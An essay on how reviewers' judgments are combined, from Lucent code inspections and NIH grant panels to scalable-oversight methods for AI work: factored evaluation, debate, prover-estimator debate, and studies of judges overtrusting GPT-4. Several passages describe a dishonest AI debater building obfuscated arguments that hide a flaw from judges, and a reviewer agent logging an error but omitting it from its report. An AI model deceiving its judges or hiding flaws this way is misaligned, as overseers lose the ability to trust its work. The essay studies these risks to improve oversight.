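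A larger share of defects first came up at meetings at Lucent than in the scenario experiment, but for the professionals, more than half of the apparent gap comes from using different denominators. Porter and colleagues report that 30 percent of the defects found at Lucent first came up at the meeting. That is a share of the defects the inspections found, while the 5.0 percent is a share of all known faults, including those everyone missed. The professionals in the experiment reported only about 27 percent of the known faults on average, so their meeting gains made up about 19 percent of the faults they reported. The students' gains made up about 10 percent.

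It doesn't explain why the earlier study of design inspections found a gain of only about 5 percent, also measured as a share of the faults found. Porter and colleagues suggest that reviewers prepare more carefully for design inspections because a design error can do more damage than a coding error. Design teams were also larger, so they may have found more of the faults beforehand.

McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, found another explanation by asking developers how they worked. Some searched for defects while reading alone and used the meeting to report them. Others read only to learn the code and began searching at the meeting. Anything the second group found counted as a meeting gain, even if they could have found it at their desks. At Lucent, gains tended to be high when particular developers were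 present, whichever team they were on. Field notes covering 40 percent of the inspections linked only 30 percent of the gains to a visible group discussion. Many of the others may have come simply from looking at the code again.

In 1995, McCarthy and colleagues compared three ways for a team to find faults in a document, using 21 graduate students in teams of three. Every team had two sessions of up to two and a half hours for each document. Some teams read the document without taking notes, then searched for faults together. Others searched individually and then met. The rest searched individually in both sessions and never met, and the researchers merged their lists. The teams that never met found 46 percent of the known faults, compared with 23 percent for those that searched before meeting and 19 percent for those that only read beforehand.

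The averages exaggerate the difference. There were only 13 inspections, and four of the five without a meeting used the water-level document, on which students generally did better. Teams without a meeting also had the highest average on each document, but half of the averages compared each rest on a single inspection. McCarthy and colleagues said they needed more data before drawing firm conclusions.

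Merging the lists without a meeting also keeps every false alarm. *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* measured this trade-off in a 2004 experiment with 54 undergraduates. Teams that met found few new defects at their meetings and fewer defects overall than people whose lists were merged without a meeting, but they also reported fewer false alarms.

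Lucent's meetings also filtered the lists, dropping an average of 26 percent of the issues each reviewer had noted. Real defects made up 13 percent of the issues on the reviewers' lists and 18 percent of those the meetings recorded. Nobody knows how many real defects the meetings dropped, because the teams decided which issues were real. Porter and colleagues assumed for part of their analysis that the number was small.

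A team could keep much of the benefit of filtering by first merging the reviewers' lists and having someone check each item with the reviewer who reported it. The team could then meet only to discuss the items still in dispute. If it recorded why it rejected each item, it could later count how many of the defects found in testing it had wrongly dismissed.

An AI reviewer can also lose findings between its notes and its report. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes an agent that reads a scientific paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to verify, open questions and other notes. Every strength and weakness in its final review must cite entries in the log. But the agent doesn't have to turn every entry into a comment, so it can log an error and still leave it out of the review.

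On papers with planted logical errors, ProReviewer's final reviews identified 27 percent of the errors, compared with 21 percent for the best alternative. Fang and colleagues also found that the log entries cited in its reviews supported 98.3 percent of the comments, and that 87.2 percent of those entries were faithful to the paper. These checks start from the finished review, so they miss errors that the agent logged but didn't report. Users could count those errors in the saved log to learn whether the agent needs to search better or report more of what it finds.

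### How a grant panel arrives at a score

Grant panels combine scores as well as criticisms. NIH reviewers score each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). After the panel discusses an application, its three assigned reviewers announce their final scores, which set a range. The other members score privately, but NIH expects anyone who scores outside the range to say so. NIH then averages the scores and multiplies the result by ten.

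Since most members may not have studied the application closely, a panel of twelve produces far fewer than twelve independent judgments.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, give a fuller account of the four research panels that Carnes and Pier described. They staged the panels because NIH keeps its own meetings confidential. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers and gave the panels overlapping selections from the 25 cancer research applications. Each panel had 8 to 12 members and discussed only the better-scoring half of its applications.

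They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed, D(observed), with the disagreement they would expect if the scores had nothing to do with the applications, D(chance):

alpha = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance)

A negative alpha means that the scores differed more than would be expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, scores are reliable if alpha is at least 0.8, while values from 0.67 to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

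Agreement within panels was much higher after discussion, probably in part because of the scoring procedure. Alpha after discussion averaged 0.55 among the assigned reviewers alone and 0.67 when the researchers included the members who were expected to keep their scores within those reviewers' range.

Three panels gave one application scores of 20, 29 and 50 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst), while the fourth panel didn't discuss it. Another application received 20 from one panel after two others had dropped it before discussion.

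Pier and colleagues conclude that discussion made the panels agree less with each other, but the evidence is weak. Agreement between panels, measured by alpha, fell from 0.23 before discussion to −0.05 afterwards. However, the 0.23 includes applications that some panels never discussed. For the discussed applications alone, alpha was already about −0.01 before discussion.

For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores widened after discussion, from 0.7 to 1.3 points on the nine-point scale. However, a panel discussed an application only if its preliminary score was good enough, which kept the preliminary scores in this comparison close together. The final scores had no such limit, so the gap would probably have widened somewhat anyway. The safer conclusion is that discussion brought the members of each panel closer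 together without bringing the panels closer to one another.

The recordings show how this could happen. In each of two panels, the assigned reviewers' preliminary scores for the same application averaged 3. After the discussion in one panel, all three reviewers announced a 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score, and all three changed to 5. That panel gave the application a final score of 50, while the other gave it 30.

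Pier and colleagues counted 71 exchanges in which reviewers explained or questioned what a score meant. In 15, someone challenged another person's score. Panels with more challenges also had more score changes, but four panels are too few to show that the challenges caused the changes. Each panel could have settled on its own meaning for a 3 or a 5 without learning how the others used the scale.

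Discussion can still affect who gets funded. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10 to 13 percent of proposals across the funding line. If a funder makes a fixed 20 awards for every 100 proposals, moving 10 proposals across the line means that five gain funding and five lose it, which replaces a quarter of the winners. The estimates don't show whether the new winners are better.

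### The same weaknesses, different scores

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) looked for the source of reviewers' disagreement by counting the strengths and weaknesses in the critiques they wrote before meeting and comparing the counts with the scores. According to UW–Madison, where the researchers worked, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

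On a scale where lower scores are better, one reviewer might give a 2 to an application with three weaknesses and a 3 to one with five, while another gives them a 4 and a 6. Both rank the applications in the same order. But if the first reviewer reads only the weaker application and the second reads only the stronger one, the weaker application gets the better score. Averaging three reviewers' scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because different applications have different sets of reviewers.

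Counting weaknesses treats a fatal flaw and a minor complaint alike, so two reviewers could list the same number and have good reason to give different scores. But severity is unlikely to fully explain why scores differ. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, had reviewers score proposals from mock critiques with controlled risks and weaknesses. Reviewers who were generally more lenient still gave better scores. Since the critiques had already identified the problems, these reviewers differed in how they scored the problems.

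A funder could ask every panel in a field to score the same few benchmark applications, as Pier and colleagues suggest, and use the results to compare the panels' standards. It could also adjust each reviewer's scores for leniency. But a reviewer with only six applications may have a poor average because those six were weak, so the adjustment could add errors.

Choosing reviewers differently may not reduce disagreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It examined factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and most of the associations with disagreement were small.

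### Whether strong applications make agreement look worse

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object to studies like these on statistical grounds, because reviewers will find it harder to agree on a ranking if the applications are all similar in quality. Pier and colleagues, for example, used only applications that NIH eventually funded, although nine of the 25 were earlier versions that it had turned down.

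The reliability of a single reviewer's score can be written as

reliability = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance in quality between applications and E is the variance in scores that reviewers give to the same application. Suppose V is 1 and E is 2 across all the applications a funder receives. Reliability is then 1/3. If a researcher keeps only strong applications and V falls to 0.1, reliability falls to 0.1 / 2.1, or about 0.05, even though the reviewers are exactly as careful as before.

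Erosheva and colleagues showed the effect with preliminary scores for 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities. Reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer's score and 0.61 for the average of three, which they describe as good. When they kept only the best-scoring applications, up to about two thirds of the total, the estimate for a single reviewer was zero. They found much the same pattern in 72 applications reviewed by another organisation, the American Institute of Biological Sciences. With only two or three reviewers per application, the usual statistical methods can also give an estimate of zero when the true reliability is higher.

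The objection undermines any claim that grant scores are arbitrary across the full range of applications, but it is less reassuring about funding decisions, which depend mostly on comparing strong applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones.

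Even a reliability of 0.61 leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose quality and scores follow bell curves and the funder supports the top-scoring fifth of applications. By a rough calculation, only about 63 percent of the winners would still be in the top fifth if enough reviewers scored every application to remove the effect of chance. The rest would take the place of applications that were better by the reviewers' own standards.

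The demonstration may also exaggerate how much the choice of applications affected Pier's results. Erosheva and colleagues selected strong applications using the same scores whose reliability they then measured. This forces the applications' average scores close together but does not remove reviewers' disagreements about each one. NIH had selected Pier's applications using other reviewers' scores, so the effect there was probably smaller. The low agreement in the simulated panels is therefore probably partly real and partly a result of which applications were chosen.

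*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research programme, found much higher agreement between reviewers than the NIH studies did, both before and after the reviewers met to settle on a score. The study attributes this partly to most of the proposals being very good. This is compatible with the NIH results, because if nearly every proposal deserves about 90 out of 100, reviewers will give similar scores but may still be unable to tell which proposal is best.

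### Scoring each criterion separately

A single overall score also hides what reviewers disagree about. When Pier ran the panels, NIH asked the assigned reviewers to score five criteria: significance, innovation, approach, investigators and environment. They also gave an overall score, which was a separate judgment rather than an average of the five. Two reviewers might therefore both give an overall 4 for different reasons. One might think the question was unimportant, and the other that the methods would not answer it.

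NIH simplified this framework for most research project applications due from January 25, 2025. Reviewers now give one score for the importance of the research, which covers significance and innovation, and another for its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the investigators and environment, but say whether the expertise and resources are appropriate for the project and explain any gap. They still give a separate overall score.

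Reviewers now treat expertise more like a pass-or-fail check. A laboratory's fame can no longer earn it a better criterion score, though it can still influence the overall score. A reviewer who thinks a team lacks a necessary skill must name the missing skill, so the rest of the panel can examine that specific concern.

Fewer criteria may make it easier for reviewers to cover each one properly, but there is less reason to expect the reviewers to agree more. Erosheva and colleagues cite research in which agreement on individual criteria was similar to agreement on overall scores, or worse. *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, a 2026 study of 39,280 review reports, found that reviewers addressed the criteria they were given but gave them very different amounts of attention. Reducing the number of criteria also doesn't specify how many points a reviewer should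 deduct for a weakness.

Researchers could evaluate the framework fairly by giving the same applications to panels using the old and new versions. Comparing NIH's scores before and after January 2025 would be less informative, because the applications also changed and panels later began discussing a smaller share of them.

Under NIH's August 2026 proposal, panels would combine their judgments as they do now, but applicants would see one of three broad categories instead of a final score. This would stop applicants from reading too much into a difference of one or two points. But two nearly identical applications could still fall into different categories, and the applicants would no longer know how close they had been.

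### Averages, votes and vetoes

Suppose three reviewers, using a scale on which lower scores are better, give one application 2, 2 and 7 and another 4, 4 and 3. Both average 3.67. All three reviewers consider the second application fairly good. Two consider the first excellent, but the third considers it poor and may have found a fatal flaw or may be a harsh scorer. The table shows the results of applying different combination rules to these scores.

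| Rule | Scores of 2, 2 and 7 | Scores of 4, 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Middle score | 2 | 4 |
| Majority vote, counting 3 or better as a yes | Accept | Reject |
| Any score of 7 or worse must be answered | Wait for an answer | No objection to answer |

Averaging works well when reviewers judge the same quality and their mistakes are mostly random. One reviewer's excessive enthusiasm then tends to cancel another's excessive severity, so an average of three NIH scores is more reliable than a single score. But averaging can hide a fatal flaw that only one reviewer noticed. If one of the three is right that the experiment can't answer its question, the other two scores shouldn't affect the decision.

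Voting has the same weakness. If each of three independent reviewers has a probability p of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least two notice it is

3p² − 2p³

A majority vote of three independent reviewers is more likely to catch a flaw than a single reviewer only when each reviewer's chance of catching it is above one half. If that chance is 70 percent, the majority catches the flaw 78 percent of the time. If it is 30 percent, about the rate at which the *BMJ*'s reviewers found planted errors, the majority catches it 22 percent of the time. In the typical inspection at Lucent, no two reviewers listed the same defect, so requiring two reviewers to report a defect independently would have discarded almost everything they found.

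When any reviewer can veto a piece of work, a flaw that only one of them notices can still block it, but so can any false alarm. The effect can be large. Suppose 10 of 100 pieces of work have a fatal flaw, and each of three reviewers has a 30 percent chance of noticing it and a 10 percent chance of wrongly reporting a fatal flaw in sound work. Suppose also that someone can check an objection before it takes effect, and upholds 90 percent of the correct objections and 20 percent of the mistaken ones.

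| Rule | Flawed works stopped, out of 10 | Sound works stopped, out of 90 | Works needing a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Any one of three can veto | 6.6 | 24.4 | 0 |
| Any one of three can object, and someone must answer | 5.9 | 4.9 | 31 |

Averaging scores can produce the same decisions as a majority vote or a veto, depending on the cutoff. Suppose three reviewers each score a work 7 if they think it has a fatal flaw and 2 if they don't. If the organisation rejects any work with an average above 4, two reviewers must object for it to be rejected, as in a majority vote. If the cutoff is 3, one objection is enough, so each reviewer has a veto. An organisation that averages scores may therefore be using either rule without having chosen it.

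In this example, requiring an answer to each objection keeps most of the veto's benefit and removes most of its false alarms. It takes 31 checks, about four fifths of them on sound work. Either kind of veto would help less if reviewers tended to miss the same flaws. If the person checking the objections upheld only half of the correct ones, the procedure would stop 3.3 flawed works, barely more than a single reviewer would.

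People can answer an objection properly only if it is specific. A calculation can test the claim that "the sample is too small to detect the expected effect," but answering "this project is too risky" means arguing about how much risk the funder should accept. Gallo and Schmaling found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did. Letting a reviewer veto anything they consider risky could therefore make a funder even more cautious.

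Some funders have let individual reviewers choose a proposal to fund. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues describe a scheme that hid applicants' identities and gave each reviewer one such choice, called a "golden ticket". This protects unusual ideas that excite one reviewer but seem only adequate to the others, which averaging the scores would tend to reject. It also makes the funder more dependent on one person's judgment, so it suits a programme that expects many of its projects to fail.

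Recio-Saucedo and colleagues also report that yes-or-no scores were as reliable as a three-level scale. A funder could use such scores for ranking, but a "no" could mean either that the reviewer found the proposal dull or that they found a fatal flaw. The form would need a separate place to report a flaw and the evidence for it.

The organisation also has to decide who can dismiss an objection. The author should reply, because the reviewer may have misunderstood the work, but authors and sponsors have an interest in finding their own answers convincing. An independent expert in the subject should decide, after the reviewer who objected has seen the reply and had a chance to say whether it resolves the problem.

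## Splitting the evaluation of AI work among judges who each see a part

Whoever rules on a reviewer's objection has to understand the work well enough to tell whether the objection is right. For some AI work, there may be no such person. A model might write a 100,000-line program, or an argument that draws on several sciences, and no expert could judge all of it even with months to do it. Researchers in scalable oversight have proposed having people judge small pieces of such work and combining their judgments by a fixed rule into a verdict on the whole.

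### Trees, summaries and debates

In factored evaluation, someone sets out an argument as a tree. The main claim rests on a few subclaims, and each subclaim rests on further subclaims or on evidence. Each judge decides only whether one claim follows from the ones directly beneath it.

Recursive summarising applies the same idea to long texts. A model summarises each passage of a book, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until one page remains. A person can check any summary against the few pages it condenses without reading the book. But if a chapter summary leaves out the murderer's confession and the person checking that chapter doesn't notice, nobody checking the later summaries will see the omission.

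In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges who won, examining only the pieces in dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large software change. One AI writes the change, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it line by line. The second disputes one line, which calls a library of ready-made code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle the debate by checking which version the company runs, without understanding the change.

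Debate could greatly reduce how much a judge has to read. If the debaters halve the disputed part of an argument in each round, 20 rounds narrow it from a million steps to one. This halving only works if the critic can tell, in each round, which half contains the mistake. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how much of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect, and concludes that very few human judgments can be enough even for complex tasks.

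### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought, a research organisation, tested factored evaluation in 2020 with people in every role. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with a small tree of subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

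Other participants judged one step each, without seeing the rest of the tree. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. At least four people judged every step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 207 steps in all. People who saw only the main claims could not tell which were true, and their median estimate was 50 percent for true and false claims alike.

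Ought had to choose which of the judges' estimates would decide whether a step passed, and how high that estimate had to be. The table shows three choices. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

| Estimate used for each step | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (almost the lowest) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
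| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The first row gives the best recall Ought could find while keeping precision above 0.8. The procedure accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, and rejected the other 14 true claims. Each judge practically had a veto, since one very low estimate for one step could get the whole tree rejected. But Ought chose this setting after seeing the results on the same 49 trees, so precision on new trees would probably be lower than 0.91. The other two settings look just as reasonable in advance, but they did little better than rejecting every claim, which would have been right 51 percent of the time.

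The experiment also does not show that splitting the argument into subclaims helped. Ought tested single-step trees too, in which quotations supported the main claim directly. With settings fitted in the same way, these trees had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36, too close to the larger trees' results to show which did better.

Ought examined the false claims that judges accepted under the second setting in the table and counted nine (the published precision implies eight). In eight of the nine, judges had overlooked missing evidence. In one of these cases, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually cared about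 the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and a quotation can't show that something is absent.

In other cases, the evidence that would have refuted a claim was scattered through the review. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, supported by quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". Several remarks elsewhere, such as a mention that one had finished college, suggested that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear. A judge who had read the whole review would probably have rejected the claim at once. The judging procedure created this interface fault, since the review itself was consistent.

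Ought suggested letting the second expert write explanations and simplifying each step, but had not tried either. The procedure rejected 12 true claims for different reasons. In eight cases, mistakes by the expert who wrote the claim or built the tree contributed to the rejection, so some judges may have been right to reject a bad argument for a true conclusion.

### The cost of the weakest-step rule

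Rejecting an argument because of one weak step makes sense if every step is necessary, but it punishes long arguments severely. Suppose judges pass each sound step with probability s, independently of the others. A sound argument with n steps then survives with probability sⁿ. If judges pass sound steps 95 percent of the time, a sound 20-step argument survives with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The judges would have to pass 99.5 percent of sound steps to accept 90 percent of sound 20-step arguments. Ought's larger trees averaged 4.2 steps, so its judges' recall of 0.42 corresponds to passing about 81 percent of sound steps. At that rate, they would accept fewer than 2 percent of sound 20-step arguments. The comparison is rough because some of the rejected trees were badly built.

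The same arithmetic can make poor judges seem good at catching errors. Judges who reject 5 percent of steps at random will reject 64 percent of 20-step arguments, whether flawed or sound, so experimenters have to report the rejection rates for both kinds.

More judges per step would help. If three people judge each step and the majority decides, a sound step passes 99.3 percent of the time and a sound 20-step argument passes 86 percent of the time, though this takes 60 judgments. But if only one judge notices a subtle flaw, the other two can outvote that judge.

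A model that carries out the steps itself has the same problem. EleutherAI, a research group, had the early language model GPT-3 evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. GPT-3 got 66 percent of the simplest ones right when it worked step by step, compared with 15 percent when it answered directly. Its step-by-step accuracy fell to 39 percent with two levels of nesting and 17 percent with three. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but any procedure that needs every step to be right still loses accuracy as the work gets longer.

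### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate avoids most of this loss because the judge looks at only a few steps. Its weakness is that a dishonest debater can build an argument in which the honest debater knows there is a mistake but can't say where it is. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose the debate is over whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it has factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each range contains none. At least one of these assertions must be false, but to identify it, the honest debater would have to find a factor. This is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty.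 If the honest debater guesses and picks a range that is empty, the dishonest debater can defend that assertion truthfully.

The judge then has little evidence that the argument is flawed, because nearly every step they could inspect is correct and the honest debater can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a long, sound argument. Distrusting every long argument would not solve the problem, because many true conclusions have no short argument to support them.

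This difficulty arose with human debaters in the OpenAI experiments that AISI cites, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that AI debaters would tend towards such arguments too. A factored evaluation would have the same problem if an AI built the tree, since the AI could choose subclaims that no judge could assess.

An earlier proposal, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The honest side can then always win with a reasonable amount of computation. But for a software change, the debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, which removes much of debate's appeal.

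### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own solution, prover-estimator debate, gives the critic an easier task. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to name the false one.

1. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
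2. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates their probabilities in turn.
3. Alice gains points if the new estimates are inconsistent with the old one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
4. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. The person's judgment replaces Bob's estimate in the last round, and later rounds carry more points than earlier ones.

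Alice also has a chance of a reward at the start, which is larger the more probable Bob considers her answer.

Suppose Alice is lying and one of the ten subclaims in her argument is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that each subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true, and also that they can't all be true. Alice now has to find a probability that is predictably too high or too low. She will probably pick a true subclaim, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point. Hiding the flaw therefore gains Alice almost nothing, and Bob wins without finding it.

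Under the main theorem, Bob can always do this, on average, with a limited amount of computing beyond what Alice uses. But the limit grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims at each level. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is only practical when Alice splits each claim into very few parts.

Bob can defeat even an honest Alice's true argument by doubting many of its subclaims slightly, so her argument has to remain convincing when each subclaim is a little uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority,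 so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. For a chain of 20 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 20 because the small doubts can add up.

The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice falls quickly as ρ and the number of levels rise. With five levels, it is one part in 4,096 when ρ is 4 and one part in 64 million when ρ is 20. It might be hard to train a model with so small a reward. Prover-estimator debate is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence than to long chains of deduction. For software, Alice would have to supply enough tests that the code would still look correct if Bob doubted any one of them. If she can't find a stable argument, the procedure rejects her answer even if it is true.

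The original 2025 version of the theory defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects the error. Nobody seems to have published a test of the procedure, and AISI lists an experiment with human participants as an open problem.

### Tests of simpler debates

Recent experiments have used short debates without this scoring system. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known technology, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

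Before the debate, 41.3 percent of the judges chose the correct claim, and afterwards 57.6 percent did. Judges who instead questioned a single AI arguing for one side did not improve. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people, a sample too small to distinguish the final score from a coin toss. When several people's judgments were pooled by weighted voting, accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

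The AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. In an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges. Whether people or models make better judges may depend heavily on the questions.

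In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated its criticisms as claims to check.

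In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. Once the critic had given its opinion, the judge checked the solution much less often and tended to summarise that opinion instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an organisation could test both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal added cost but made no measurable difference.

None of these debates was long enough to hide a flaw among hundreds of steps, so their results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, which become more dangerous as they get longer.

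### Judges who already know the AI's answer

Human judges can also fail because they trust the system they are checking. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated which of two possible answers was right, then saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4. They knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate.

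Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. This is a simple way to divide a hard judgment into smaller questions that a non-expert can investigate. The suggestions didn't help, as participants who received them answered 73 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 74 percent for those who didn't. GPT-4 alone was right 75 percent of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers without doing research.

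On average, the research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Their confidence rose less than it did for correct answers, so the research helped somewhat in telling the two apart. Many participants took a lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Experts later judged that only 39 percent of GPT-4's suggestions about its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

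Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to an AI model outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants were most accurate when they didn't converse with the model at all, and longer conversations went with lower accuracy. This fits a simple strategy of answering the questions one knows and trusting the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 20 percent of the answers and the model gets 75 percent of the others right. Together they will score

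0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80

which is better than either alone, although the person has not caught a single mistake on an unfamiliar question. The strategy provides no oversight once the model knows everything the person knows.

These were simple procedures with non-expert judges, and Recchia and colleagues caution that stronger ones, such as longer debates, might do better. Factored evaluation may reduce the bias in one respect, because someone judging a low-level step doesn't need to know which conclusion it supports. Ought's procedure hid this from most of its judges. But a judge who knows that a capable AI wrote the step may still give it the benefit of the doubt. Future experiments could test whether their procedure does better than the simplest alternative, which is to accept everything the AI says.

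### Rejecting an answer and finding its flaw

A judge can reject a wrong answer without finding the error. Few experiments can detect this, because they record only whether the verdict was right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections of long solutions for testing whether judges find the actual errors. The collections cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or described its errors. In the mixed collection, they labelled more than 4,000 individual sentences.

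Recchia and colleagues asked AI models from 2024 and 2025 to judge the solutions and explain any error. Some models were about equally good at spotting flawed solutions but differed widely in how well they identified the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, for instance, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but explained the errors less accurately. In the hardest task, the models had to evaluate arguments about computer programs, where each argument reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The best model identified the faulty reasoning in 40 percent of the arguments and human programmers did so in 26 percent, although the programmers disagreed about what counted as the flaw.

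Researchers could use the labelled sentences to measure the quantities that matter most for factored evaluation. They could show judges one sentence at a time, count how often the judges pass sound sentences and reject flawed ones, and then measure how much the judges improve when they see the whole solution. The results would depend on the errors in the collection, some of which experts or models introduced on purpose. A model trying to deceive its judges might make different errors. An AI model also decided whether each explanation matched the experts', which could favour some ways of describing an error.

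Some faults can be found only by comparing the whole solution with the purpose of the task, which judges who each see one step can't do. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes solutions to science problems that reach the right answer by a shortcut. A model asked for a mathematical analysis might instead find the number by repeated trial, halving the range of possible values each time. Every step is correct, but the solution contains none of the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. When the researchers used a step-by-step checker to look for such shortcuts, only about 42 percent of the solutions it flagged contained one.

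### Proofs that a machine can join together

Computer-checked proofs avoid most of these problems because a machine verifies both the parts and how they fit together. One example is Anthropic's September 2026 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A team of Claude agents wrote the 13-million-line proof in eleven days in the language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

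The agents divided the work using Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared tree of mathematical statements and their dependencies. Columbia DAPLab (2026), which built the platform, reports that early attempts without it failed because agents lost track of the work and repeated one another's. The tree let agents prove fixed statements separately, as the groups working on the Kepler proof had. Lean checked each proof and checked that every later step used the statement exactly as written.

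Lean checks whether the subclaims support the main claim, so no person has to make that judgment, which Ought's judges often got wrong. If a subclaim leaves a gap, Lean rejects the step that depends on it. Under the weakest-step rule, reviewers who wrongly rejected just one line in a million would almost never pass a correct proof of 13 million lines. Lean avoids this problem because a working proof checker doesn't reject valid steps at random.

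People did not have to review most of the statements either. According to Anthropic's technical report, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. A badly chosen intermediate statement could waste days of work, but it could not make a false theorem pass, because Lean rejects any proof that relies on something unproved.

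People still have to check a few things that Lean can't settle for them.

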